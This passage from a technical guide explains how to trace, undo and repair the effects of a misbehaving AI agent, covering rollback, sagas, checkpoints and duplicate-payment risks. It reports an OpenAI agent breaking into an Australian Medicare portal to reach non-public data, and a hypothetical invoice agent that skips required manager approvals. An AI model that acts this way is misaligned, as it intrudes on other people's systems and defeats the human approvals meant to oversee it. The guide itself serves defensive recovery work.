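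The invoice company could make the same kind of mistake. An employee who finds no order at 03:00 and creates one at 05:00 may pay a supplier twice, because the bank could have released the original from its fraud check in between. The staff should check again right before each correction. They should also keep automatic clean-up off until they have finished, since it removes old records whether or not somebody still needs them.

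### Effects that outlive or clash with other work

Unknown outcomes account for three of the eight anomalies in Trofimov and Novikov's catalogue. The other five can occur even when every tool call succeeds and the log is complete:

| Anomaly | Example | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Residue | An agent buys a non-refundable flight, then abandons the trip because it is over budget | Effects that remain from cancelled work |
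| Premature effect | An agent sends a job offer, and a manager then refuses approval | Effects that happened before the decision they needed |
| Contaminated effect | One part of a run reserves a room and another sends invitations naming it, then the first part is cancelled | Surviving effects that rely on cancelled ones |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents start from the same version of a file and publish incompatible changes | Changes to one item by separate runs |
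| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the company later withdraws | What outsiders did before the withdrawal |

The 28 wrongly approved payments are premature effects. Managers may still approve some of them in the morning, and those would need no repair.

Trofimov and Novikov also identify three things that no software on the agent's side can guarantee for black-box tools. Such software can't generally repair a clash between two irreversible changes, so something has to put them in order beforehand. It can't undo an outsider's reaction to an effect by undoing the effect. And it can't ensure that irreversible effects in separate systems either all happen or none do. A crash between an urgent payment and its email leaves one without the other, so the staff have to check all three systems for every invoice.

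### Tracing what others built on the agent's output

Contaminated effects and phantom compensations are hard to find because the evidence is in the work of other people and programs. For instance, the invoice agent's log contains nothing that would lead an investigator to the transfer somebody made based on a second agent's cash forecast.

*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) proposes recording both what each task reads and what it writes, which together form the task's "footprint". The software that coordinates the agents would link every change to the tasks that later used it, and each task would pass an identifier to every tool it calls. Helpers would get identifiers nested inside the task's, so staff could isolate a helper's work without touching the rest.

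With such records, staff can trace the effects mechanically. They start with the suspect ledger entries and list every task that read one. They add everything those tasks wrote afterwards, then the tasks that read that output, and repeat until the list stops growing. The forecast would appear on the first pass and the transfer on the second, if someone had recorded who used the forecast. Tasks that aren't on the list can continue.

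Mraz and colleagues show how easy these dependencies are to miss. In one of their coding tasks, an agent deleted a field that a rarely run section of another agent's code still used. Each agent finished its own part successfully, and the problem surfaced only when the final tests failed. When the researchers gave the failed plan back to the planning model, it identified the missing dependencies, and the corrected plan worked. So dependencies can sometimes be reconstructed afterwards, although this was a single task with a test suite to reveal the fault.

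The method tends to overstate what the agent used. An agent that loaded the whole ledger counts as having used every entry in it, even if it needed only one supplier's entries. The staff can narrow the list by redoing the forecast without the 28 bad invoices and seeing whether the result changes enough to matter.

Footprints are still mostly a proposal. Mraz and colleagues know of no software that tracks conflicts across agents' memory, the coordinating program and outside systems. Until such software exists, a company can use access logs to see who opened the ledger or downloaded a report since 23:00, and ask them what they did with it.

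### Telling the people affected

An organisation's access logs cover only its own systems, so the only way to trace an agent's effects elsewhere is to tell the owners of the affected systems. This matters most when the agent had no right to be in a system, because the company that ran the agent could commit a second intrusion by querying it. Only the system's owner can complete the reconciliation, and the owner first has to know that there is something to check.

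Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs such a case from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data.

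OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public at the United Nations the following week (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026).

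Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told parliament that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He said that going directly to government officials would have been more appropriate and that OpenAI now reports such incidents immediately (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

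OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, and better monitoring could have shortened that. If logs had been kept for only 30 days, the agent's records would have been gone before the review reached them. OpenAI then waited another 29 days before telling the agency. That delay is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew which system its agent had entered, and the agency remained unaware of the vulnerability.

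The email's contents were more useful than its timing. It described how the agent got in, said the agent had read internal files and settings and created a small test file, and offered supporting evidence. It also said OpenAI's own review had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, or deleted anything. The agency still had to check its server.

An organisation in this position should phone someone responsible for the affected system as soon as it identifies that system, and keep trying until someone acknowledges the message. The first report can be incomplete, but it should give the times, the credential or weakness the agent used, anything the agent created or changed, and what the investigators haven't checked yet.

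The invoice company has easier decisions to make. It should phone the bank at once about the wrongly approved urgent payment. The suppliers behind the other 27 wrongly approved invoices have received emails telling them to expect payment, but few will read them before their offices open. A message sent by 07:00, explaining that the payment is under review, would reach most of the suppliers before they ship anything.

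## Undoing and repairing the agent's work

By 03:00 the invoice company's staff know which of the agent's effects are wrong, and they have three ways to deal with each. Rollback restores stored data from an earlier copy. Compensation adds a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as a refund for a charge. Correcting forward leaves the effect in place and changes what happens next. For example, if the agent paid a supplier €80 too much, the company can pay €80 less next month.

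| Repair | Works best when | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The organisation owns the data and nobody else has changed it since | Nothing in the data itself, but good work done since then disappears too |
| Compensation | An opposite action exists, and other people have used the system in the meantime | A record of both actions, any fees, and whatever people did in between |
| Correcting forward | No opposite action exists, or it would cost more than the error | The original effect |

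The staff should choose a repair for each effect separately, because one bad invoice may need several kinds. Rollback suits the files in the agent's sandbox but is a poor choice for the ledger. Restoring the ledger from a 23:00 copy would remove the 28 bad entries, but also 322 good ones and anything colleagues had posted since. The ledger would also no longer match the bank's records, because the bank has already sent 12 of the payments. Mraz and colleagues point out that a rollback would have to return files, databases and outside services to the same point in the task, though each keeps versions differently or not at all.

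The choice between compensation and correcting forward often depends on how much work each takes. Getting €80 back from a supplier takes an email, a bank transfer and staff time at both companies, while deducting it from the next invoice takes one line. If the amount is €80,000, or the company will never use the supplier again, it should ask for the money straight away. Correcting forward can also mean supplying what was missing, such as a manager's late approval of one of the 28 invoices.

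### Restoring files completely

Even a rollback of ordinary files can miss some changes. Programmers often use Git, which records versions of a project's files, to recover from an agent's mistake. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 15 trials in which a scripted agent took a bad step, rolled it back and tried to continue. Two common Git commands each left a median of 73 differences from the original files, partly because they ignore files that Git isn't tracking. The agent couldn't continue properly in any trial. Adding a command that deletes untracked files fixed 12 of the 15, but the other three failed because Git hadn't restored the files' permissions.

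Cordon, the researchers' own system, lets the agent change only a shadow copy of the files. It also queues outgoing messages, much as Atomix does. A rollback discards the shadow copy, which took about four milliseconds and worked in all 15 trials.

Before copying any changes back, Cordon checks the task as a whole, which can reveal harm that no single step shows. For example, an agent investigating an outage might read a log containing a secret key, summarise the log, and post the summary to colleagues. Each step is routine, but together they could leak the key. Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 test workflows, compared with 14 for adaptations of existing defences. The researchers designed these workflows to contain risks spread over several steps, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

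If a command may have run only partway before a crash, Cordon leaves the task for a person to review, because it can't prove how far the command got. It also can't recall a message it has already released, so it keeps a record for whoever has to compensate for the message.

### Knight Capital: a rollback that made things worse

A complete rollback can still do harm if the earlier version is no longer safe. This happened at Knight Capital, a US stock-trading firm, on 1 August 2012, though no AI agent was involved. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in a 2013 order against the firm.

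Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends them to the market. The code reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, and a change in 2005 had disconnected the part that signalled when an order was complete. Staff installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. When trading opened, orders carrying the flag reached that server and started Power Peg, which sent out trades without stopping.

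While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers went back to the old code, so the flag started Power Peg on them too. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

The old code had been safe only as long as no order used the flag. So before rolling back to an older version, someone should check what has changed around it since it last ran. An agent's older instructions might refer to a tool option that now does something else. Knight's staff were also experimenting while the router was still trading. If they had stopped it first, the mistaken rollback would have done no damage until they restarted it, and trying the change on one server would have revealed the mistake.

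### Keeping the good work done since

The invoice company wants to undo the work on 28 invoices and keep everything else. Operators of other systems have long had the same problem. Aaron Brown and David Patterson addressed it in *Undo for Operators* (2003), which describes an email server with an undo function for its operators.

A program in front of the server recorded users' requests, such as delivering or deleting a message. If an operator made a mistake, such as installing a filter that damaged incoming mail, the operator rewound the server to a copy from before the mistake and then repaired the filter. The system then replayed the recorded requests through the corrected filter, so users kept the changes they had made since. If the replay altered something a user had already seen, the system could leave a message explaining the change.

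Replaying an agent's work is harder because a model that gets the same invoice twice may treat it differently. Mraz and colleagues suggest logging every model output and tool response so that a replay can reuse them. This works after a crash, but if the agent misbehaved, reusing the whole log would repeat its mistakes. If the company rewound its ledger, it would have to limit the replay to the 322 decisions that passed reconciliation and its own employees' entries. It would also have to block the replay from reaching the bank and the email system, or suppliers would get the same payments and emails twice.

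Kim, Wang, Zeldovich and Kaashoek took a more selective approach in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010). Their system, Retro, records which programs read and change which files. Once an administrator has identified an attacker's action, Retro restores only the files that action affected and reruns the legitimate programs that used them. If a program would receive the same input as before, Retro doesn't need to rerun it or anything that depends only on it. In tests with ten attacks, Retro could often repair the damage without a user's help. But recording file activity in such detail slowed programs by 35% to 127% and produced 4 to 150 gigabytes of logs a day.

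That is a lot of overhead for a busy server, but an agent workflow could record much less because the harness already handles every tool call. The invoice company doesn't need a full replay either. Each invoice has its own ledger entry, so the staff can correct 28 entries and leave the rest alone. Keeping units of work separate like this can make later repairs much easier. If the agent had posted one combined entry for each hour's invoices, someone would have had to split those entries first.

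### Sagas: undoing steps in reverse order

The company can't restore the bank's records or a supplier's inbox to an earlier state, so it has to rely on compensation there. The standard way to organise compensation comes from *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), which addressed long database transactions that held on to resources and delayed shorter ones. The paper proposed dividing a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, and letting other work run between them. The database guarantees that either all the transactions in the saga finish or compensating transactions make up for those that did.

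Each step T therefore has a compensating step C. If a saga has four steps and the fourth one fails, the sequence is:

T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄ fails, C₃, C₂, C₁

For one invoice, T₁ is the ledger entry, T₂ the payment order and T₃ the email. To undo all three, the company sends the supplier a correction, cancels the payment order, and then reverses the ledger entry.

Reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the company reversed the ledger entry first and then failed to cancel the payment, the bank would pay a bill that no longer appeared in the books. But reverse order is only a safe default. Cancelling the payment doesn't depend on correcting the email, so staff can cancel the payment first if the bank is about to process it.

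*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. It keeps a graph of which operations depend on which others, and under what conditions, so that it can undo only the affected operations. In one example, agents plan errands before a wedding and then receive a traffic alert. The graph shows which parts of one guest's journey are affected, and that his later visits to a gift shop and a tailor may need to change.

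### What a compensation can't restore

Each step of a saga takes effect immediately, so other people can see it and act on it before the compensation runs. Cancelling a flight may return the fare minus a fee, but the seat may have gone to someone else. Withdrawing a job offer doesn't restore the job the candidate has just left. Trofimov and Novikov list these as phantom compensations.

A designer can reduce this problem by putting irreversible steps at the end of each unit of work. The invoice agent already sends its email last, but if the invoice is urgent, the payment has gone out by then. After an irreversible step takes effect, the workflow should usually finish the job or correct problems with new steps, because undoing the earlier steps would make the records no longer match what happened.

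Compensations can also fail. The deadline for cancelling may have passed, the service may be down, or its reply may get lost. Kang and colleagues describe the undo sequences that POLAR finds as hypotheses, with no proof that recovery will succeed. Every compensation needs the same protection as the original action, including a log entry before the request and an idempotency key. The program can retry after a pause if the fault looks temporary, but a person has to take over if the service refuses outright.

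When one compensation fails, others may have to change. For example, if the bank refuses to cancel a payment, the staff should keep the ledger entry instead of reversing it as planned, because the money will still leave the account. They should also record that the supplier owes the money back. A failed compensation should halt only the compensations that depend on it.

### Systems that undo an agent's steps

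Some systems rely largely on a language model to plan how to undo work, while others leave most of the planning to fixed code. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which fixed code logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If that fails too, RAC compensates for all the completed steps in reverse order and tells the agent what happened so it can decide what to do next.

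Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary agent and with SagaLLM, which has a model plan the whole task, including the compensations. On simulated customer-service tasks, the ordinary agent succeeded in 82% of airline, 90% of retail and 45% of telecom cases. RAC and SagaLLM both reached 97% to 100% in all three. A run could also count as a success if the agent declined the task without leaving stray effects.

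The two systems differed more when the task description hadn't mentioned the problem that occurred. One task involved scheduling jobs on machines that had broken down permanently. With the usual limits removed, SagaLLM made ten new plans, ran about 34,000 needless compensations and gave up after using five million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run, so a working version from its own developers might do better.

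RAC wasn't fully reliable either. In another task, the agent had to book three flights. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC managed this in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and the ordinary agent in none. With the stronger GPT-5.4, none of them managed it in three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but the results suggest that a better model alone won't make undo reliable. In these tests RAC still used a model to work out which tool undoes which, but a complete inventory of actions would settle that in advance.

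RAC also has a risky default of treating a tool as free of side effects if it can't find a compensation for it. Perera and colleagues chose this because otherwise a harmless command, such as printing text, would cause an error. But RAC could then report that it had completely rolled back the invoice agent's work even though 650 emails were still in suppliers' inboxes. Calls to a tool without a listed compensation should appear in the report as unrepaired unless someone has marked the tool harmless.

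*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. STRATUS refuses any action that can't be undone and, where possible, replaces it with a safer one, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. It records the state of the system before each attempted repair, which can contain up to 20 commands. Afterwards it checks whether a severity score, based on the number of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines, has risen. If it has, an undo agent reverses the commands in order.

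In one of the researchers' examples, a faulty software update raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. The undo agent works mechanically through a stack of recorded changes, without any real intelligence. The researchers credit the idea of a system-wide undo to Brown and Patterson.

The STRATUS experiments show most clearly what undo adds. STRATUS with the GPT-4o model fixed nine of 13 simulated faults when it could undo a failed attempt and try again. It fixed two when limited to one attempt, and three when it could retry but had to continue from the state its last attempt had left. Most of the benefit therefore came from returning to a known state before trying again. Retrying with undo took longer, though, averaging 812 seconds per problem compared with 73 for a single attempt.

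The severity score would not have helped the invoice company. Unapproved payments don't trigger alerts or break machines, so STRATUS would have kept all 28. An automatically triggered undo can only respond to faults that its checks detect. The researchers also concede that perfect undo isn't practical for every change, especially those involving outside services.

None of these results comes from an agent doing a company's everyday work. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of reliability research, found that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, and found only one study of agent applications in production.

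### Who should carry out the repair

The quickest option is to let the agent repair its own mistakes. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested this in *AIR* with agents based on GPT-5. A developer writes rules, each naming a tool, a condition to check after the agent uses it, and the steps to take if something has gone wrong. For example, after running code, the agent checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, it deletes the copy, looks for others, ends the task, and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

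The agents repaired most incidents when repair was possible. An agent working in a simulated home repaired about 92% of incidents, such as coffee poured onto a television. A browser agent repaired 43 of 47 incidents and failed to notice three of the others. A coding agent repaired all 122 incidents in seven categories. The researchers did not test repair in the other 18 categories of coding incidents, such as sensitive files posted online, because they considered the harm irreversible or repair not applicable.

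When Xiao and colleagues removed the written steps and let the agents work out their own repairs, success fell from 92% to 81% in the home and from 98% to 77% in the browser, and repairs took about 30% longer. (The 98% seems to leave out the three unnoticed incidents.) The undo instructions in the inventory are worth writing out step by step, whoever follows them. A person should check any steps that a model drafts, because some of those in the study were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

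These results are weak evidence about agents stopped for misbehaving. The agents in the study mostly caused harm by following risky instructions, and they treated the repair as one more instruction. Nobody tested agents that had decided to ignore a rule or had concealed what they did. AIR relies on the agent to judge whether an incident has occurred. The invoice agent had decided that it didn't need managers' approval, so it might see nothing to repair. It would also need its credentials back to make any repairs. Even an agent that is trying to help can be wrong about what it did, like the Gemini agent that looked for lost files in a folder that had never existed.

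Self-repair makes sense after an ordinary fault, such as a booking that failed halfway. After misbehaviour, the old agent should at most answer questions.

Mraz and colleagues suggest handing the record of partial effects to a fresh agent. That could work well for repairs that take some understanding, such as fixing half-edited code or drafting 28 different letters. But a new agent running the same model may make the same mistake or follow the same hidden instructions. It is safer to use a different model, give it read-only access to the affected systems, and have a person or a program check its proposals.

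Fixed code is better for repairs the designer has already listed, such as cancelling a payment order or reversing a ledger entry. It does the same thing every time, but this also means one wrong line could spoil every entry it touches. The staff should try it on one or two items and check the result before running it on the rest. People should decide everything that depends on judgement, such as whether to approve a late invoice, what to tell a supplier, or what to do when a compensation fails.

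### Repairing the invoices

The company can now finish the job. Suppose the managers arrive at 08:00, review the 28 invoices that skipped approval, and approve 20 of them. They reject the other eight, including the one the agent paid urgently.

| Effects after 23:00 | No repair needed | Repair for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 338 held payments | 311, released before 06:00 | Keep 27 on hold, then release 20 and cancel seven |
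| 12 sent payments | 11 | Recover one from the supplier |
| 350 ledger entries | 322 | Mark 28 as awaiting approval, then confirm 20, reverse seven, and record a debt for the one already paid |
| 350 emails | 322 | Tell 27 suppliers that payment is under review, then tell all 28 the outcome |

The bank's 06:00 deadline determines which steps come first. Before then, a program checks each of the 311 good payments one last time and releases it. The staff also cancel the duplicate payment from 21:40, which was never on hold and would otherwise go out. They still wait for the bank's answer on the two payments with unknown outcomes.

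The other 27 payments stay on hold, because cancelling them all would mean creating 20 of them again a few hours later. If the bank can't hold an order past 06:00, the staff have to cancel all 27. They should then confirm each cancellation before creating a new order, or a supplier could get paid twice.

The ledger is less urgent, but the eight rejected invoices need two different corrections. For the seven unpaid ones, the program posts a reversing entry that refers to the original, so an auditor can see both. The money for the urgent invoice has left the bank and the books have to show that, so the staff leave the payment entry in place and record that the supplier owes the money back. All the corrections share a reference, so the company can find and reverse them if the repair turns out to be wrong.

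Nobody can take back the emails. The 27 suppliers who got the 07:00 message get a second one once the managers have decided. The supplier with the urgent payment didn't need the 07:00 message, because the agent's email correctly said that money was on its way. The company phones that supplier after 08:00 to ask for the money back. If the supplier refuses, the company can deduct the amount from its next invoice or pursue the debt in the usual way.

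## Saving checkpoints and restarting from them

By mid-morning the invoice company has dealt with the agent's mistakes, but 550 invoices are still unprocessed. The company can return the stopped run to a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the run's state, or begin a new run. Restoring a checkpoint after a crash spares the agent from repeating hours of good work, but restoring one after misbehaviour may bring the problem back. In both cases, the restored agent can repeat payments it has already made.

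### What a checkpoint has to hold

An agent can continue properly only if it finds everything it would have had without the interruption. For most agents, that means five things:

| Part | In the invoice run | If the checkpoint leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The instructions and the steps so far | The agent loses its place and perhaps its rules |
| Long-term memory | Notes about suppliers from earlier nights | The agent works from notes that don't match its context |
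| Files | Downloaded invoices, a half-written report | The agent looks for work that no longer exists |
| Processes | A script that converts scanned invoices into text | Commands fail because they rely on a program that isn't running |
| Released effects | Every ledger entry, payment order and email so far | The agent does them again |

Designers can easily overlook processes when deciding what a checkpoint should save. DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026) describes a tool that a Columbia University group built for command-line work. The tool saves processes along with background jobs and the current session's settings.

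In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a checkpoint is incomplete. They replayed recordings of agents completing tasks, crashed each run at a random point and restored it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, only 8% to 13% of runs ended correctly when the checkpoint held just the conversation. Adding the files raised this to between 28% and 42%, and adding the processes as well raised it to 100%. A live model can repair some of the damage, but in a smaller test it finished only 34% of tasks when restored from only the conversation and files.

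On code repair tasks, restoring the conversation and files was enough every time, because those tasks rarely leave programs running. A designer can therefore leave running processes out of the checkpoint if the agent only edits files. For the invoice agent, the list of released effects matters most, because nearly all its work ends up in outside services.

All parts of a checkpoint have to come from the same moment. Suppose an agent fixes a security flaw, tests the fix and notes that the tests passed. If a restore brings back the files from before the fix but keeps the note, the agent may release the flawed version as if it had passed the tests.

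Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five existing systems in *Safe to Resume* by restoring a random checkpoint in each of 1,735 runs. In 67% of runs, the checkpoint left out something that affected the task, and in 28% it combined parts from different moments. The one system that saved a whole virtual machine had neither problem. AI agents did most of this analysis, though the researchers checked results by hand and found few errors.

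### Saving without slowing the agent

Saving everything after every step is safe but can be slow. When 96 sandboxes shared one machine, saving this often made some tasks take up to 3.78 times as long, which was worse than starting them over after a crash.

Crab avoids most of this work by checking through the operating system, after each step, whether any files or processes have changed. Between 70% and 87% of steps had changed nothing, so Crab saved no checkpoint after them. After the other steps, it saves a checkpoint while the agent waits for the model's next reply, and holds the reply back until the save is finished. Half of the saves took about 0.1 seconds or less, and 99% took about a second or less. Even with one crash per task, runs finished within 1.9% of the time they would have taken with no crash and no checkpoints.

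*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes saving faster still by copying only what has changed. To save the files, it freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty layer on top, so it can go back by switching layers. To save a process, it makes a frozen copy that shares the original's memory until one of them changes something. It saves both while the agent is idle between actions, so they always match. A save takes about 11 milliseconds and a restore about two, compared with roughly 1,070 and 425 for E2B, a commercial sandbox system.

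DeltaBox is designed for agents that try many approaches and for model training, both of which need thousands of quick restores. It keeps its frozen copies in the memory of the machine running the agent, so a company also needs copies elsewhere in case it loses that machine. Neither DeltaBox nor Crab can restore outside services. Crab also reruns any command that a crash interrupted, which is fine for a calculation but could send an email twice.

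Some everyday tools save much less. According to Nous Research's guide *Checkpoints and /rollback*, its Hermes agent has checkpoints off by default because most users never restore one. When turned on, Hermes copies a project's files before changing them, but it skips files over 10 megabytes and takes no checkpoints when working in a container. If a copy fails, Hermes continues without it. That may suit a personal assistant, but an agent that changes important data should wait until its checkpoint exists. Hermes's practice of saving the current files before restoring old ones is worth adopting, because it lets the user undo a mistaken restore.

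### How often to save

Saving checkpoints more frequently takes more time but reduces the work lost in a crash. John Young published a simple formula for the best interval between checkpoints in 1974, and John Daly refined it in 2006.

Let C be the time one save takes, M the average time between restores, and T the time between saves. Saving uses a share C / T of the agent's time. Each restore loses half an interval of work on average, so restores use a share T / (2 × M). The total is

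C / T + T / (2 × M)

which is smallest when the two shares are equal. That gives

T = √(2 × C × M)

If a save takes one minute and the agent needs a restore every 50 hours, or 3,000 minutes, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 3,000), or about 77 minutes. Saving and lost work then take about 2.6% of the agent's time. Saving twice or half as often raises this only to 3.2%, so rough estimates of the save time and the time between restores are good enough.

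The best interval between saves gets shorter as saving gets faster. It is ten minutes when a save takes one second, which is typical of Crab's slowest saves, and about one minute when a save takes 11 milliseconds, as with DeltaBox. At those speeds, the designer can ignore the formula and save whenever the agent finishes a unit of work, such as an invoice. This also avoids restoring an agent halfway through a payment.

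### How long to keep checkpoints

The formula assumes that somebody notices a failure immediately. That is reasonable for a crash, but the invoice agent had been skipping approvals since 23:00, three and a half hours before the staff stopped it. With a save every 77 minutes from 20:00, its checkpoints are from 21:17, 22:34, 23:51, 01:08 and 02:25. The three newest were saved after the skipping began, so the newest clean one is the fourth newest, from 22:34. A harness that kept only the latest checkpoint would have nothing useful to restore.

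If D is the longest delay the company expects between the start of a fault and the stop, it needs to keep

D / T, rounded up, plus 1

checkpoints. Here that is 210 / 77, rounded up to 3, plus 1, which makes 4. Saving more often increases the number: with a save every five minutes, the company would need 43. Hermes keeps at most 20 per project. If it saved once per invoice, those 20 would cover just 12 minutes. A better rule is to keep every checkpoint from the last hour, one per hour for the past few days, and one per day after that.

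A checkpoint from before 23:00 may still contain the cause. The agent might have read a misleading instruction at 21:00 and not acted on it until 23:00. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found such delays in 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering research questions. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared after a median gap of 67% of the run. In a run as long as the invoice agent's, the 18% point would be about 21:10, before the first 77-minute checkpoint. The harness should therefore always keep a copy of the starting state.

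Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have made the same mistake again. In the other four, the fault had spread to state the agent shared with others.

These figures are tentative because an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, annotated the runs, and nobody has yet checked its annotations against human ones. Human annotators had already labelled 88 of the runs, though their labels answered a slightly different question. Claude placed the fault within one step of the labelled mistake in 59% of those runs. None of the runs changed an outside system, so restoring the agent's own state would probably be enough even less often for agents that send payments and emails.

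### What an agent should remember after going back

Most agents in that study recovered poorly on their own. They or their tools noticed something wrong in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the underlying mistaken belief.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this with *AgentRewind*, which lets a stuck agent return to an earlier checkpoint of its choice. The agent first writes a note about what it has learned. AgentRewind then restores the agent's context and files from the checkpoint and adds the note. In one task, an agent repaired a software library, then ran a catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six test files. The agent returned to the checkpoint before that run, which kept its repairs and restored the test files, and ran the program again with the right setting.

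On 82 long engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised the success rate of the GPT-5.4 model from 62.2% to 87.8%. Leaving out any part of the method removed most of the gain:

| What the agent got back | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it carried on from where it was | 62.2% |
| Old context, old files and the note | 87.8% |
| Old files and the note, but it kept its newer context | 65.9% |
| Old context and old files, but no note | 51.2% |
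| Old context and the note, but it kept its newer files | 43.9% |

Two of the partial restores did worse than no restore. The 65.9% result is the most relevant to misbehaviour because it suggests that an agent's old reasoning continues to mislead it even after its files are restored. A short note about the failure helped much more than the full history.

These gains depended on a test program that reported which requirement the agent had failed. Nobody told the invoice agent that it was doing anything wrong, so it would have had no reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Also, AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace.

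### Why a restored agent pays twice

If the company restored the invoice agent from its 22:34 checkpoint, the agent's state would show 257 invoices processed, when it has processed 650. Without a list of payments already ordered, the agent could order payment for the other 393 again.

Changing when the harness saves doesn't solve this. If it saves after a payment, a crash before the save leaves no record of the payment, and the restored agent pays again. If it marks the payment as done beforehand, a crash before the payment means the supplier isn't paid. Wu, Li and colleagues caused a failure between the action and the save in 96 workflows. Recovery went wrong in 90 of them when the save came after the action and in 93 when it came before.

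An idempotency key prevents a double payment only if the repeated request carries the same key, and a language model may write a new one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a simulated bank that rejected any transfer that reused a reference. The agent made up a random reference and sent the money, and the researchers then restored it to a checkpoint from just before the transfer. In all ten trials with a restore, the agent wrote a new reference and the bank accepted a second payment. There were no second payments in ten trials without a restore.

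Setting the model to give its most predictable answers doesn't reliably help, since small hardware rounding differences can still change its output. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated or leftover effects in every one. None guaranteed that each action would happen exactly once. This is another reason to have the harness, rather than the model, build the key.

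### Permissions that reappear

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves one payment, the agent makes it, and staff then restore a checkpoint saved between the approval and the payment. The approval now appears unused to the agent, which may apply it to a different payment.

Zheng and colleagues tried this with a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine, and the service accepted the reused approval in both attempts. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every reuse. The same thing can happen without an agent. A user of HashiCorp Vault, which stores passwords and keys, reported that a single-use token had reappeared after a restore.

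The record of used approvals therefore has to be in the payment system, where restoring the agent can't change it. Each approval should also name the invoice, the supplier and the amount. Even then, the approval may be out of date. If the supplier changed its bank details at midnight, an agent restored from 22:34 would still have the old account number. Wu, Li and colleagues found relevant outside changes in 11% of their restored runs, so a restored agent should read important facts again before acting on them.

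### Replaying the old result or starting a new branch

Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy called ACRFence, which sits between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model compares each new request with that record. It ignores details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and checks those that show the intended action, such as the recipient and the amount.

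If the new request means the same as an old one, ACRFence replays the old result without repeating the action. If the request differs, for instance by naming another supplier, ACRFence blocks it and shows what happened before. The action can then go ahead only if someone explicitly starts a fork, a new branch of the run with its own identifier. If the request relies on an approval that has already been used, ACRFence tells the agent before the agent makes the call.

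The idea is sensible, but Zheng and colleagues tested only the problem and haven't built or evaluated the remedy. The language model that compares requests could make mistakes or be misled by a deliberately confusing request. For invoices, fixed code can do the comparison more reliably, because the invoice number identifies each payment. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a related remedy called REMIT, which works inside the agent framework.

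A record of past actions isn't enough after a repair, though. Suppose the staff cancelled a payment, a manager later approved it, and the new agent tries to send it. ACRFence as described would find the original request and return "payment created", so the supplier would never get the money. The list of released effects therefore has to include the results of the repair and mark each payment as sent, on hold or cancelled.

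### Restarting after misbehaviour

After an ordinary crash, the harness can restart the agent automatically once it has checked whether the last action took effect. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), restores the latest checkpoint whenever it retries a crashed test. If someone stopped the agent for misbehaviour, however, an automatic restart would bring the same agent back. The stop command should therefore record why the run ended, and the harness should not restart a run stopped for misbehaviour until the company has met five conditions.

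The new run should start with a clean memory, containing only the company's original instructions and the reconciled list of invoices. Staff should also set aside any long-term notes the agent wrote that night until someone has read them. The invoice company has little reason to restore the old context, even from 22:34, because each invoice is a separate job and a new agent needs almost nothing from the earlier invoices. A programming agent that has spent hours working out how a system fits together would lose more by starting over, so restoring an early checkpoint may be worth the extra checking.

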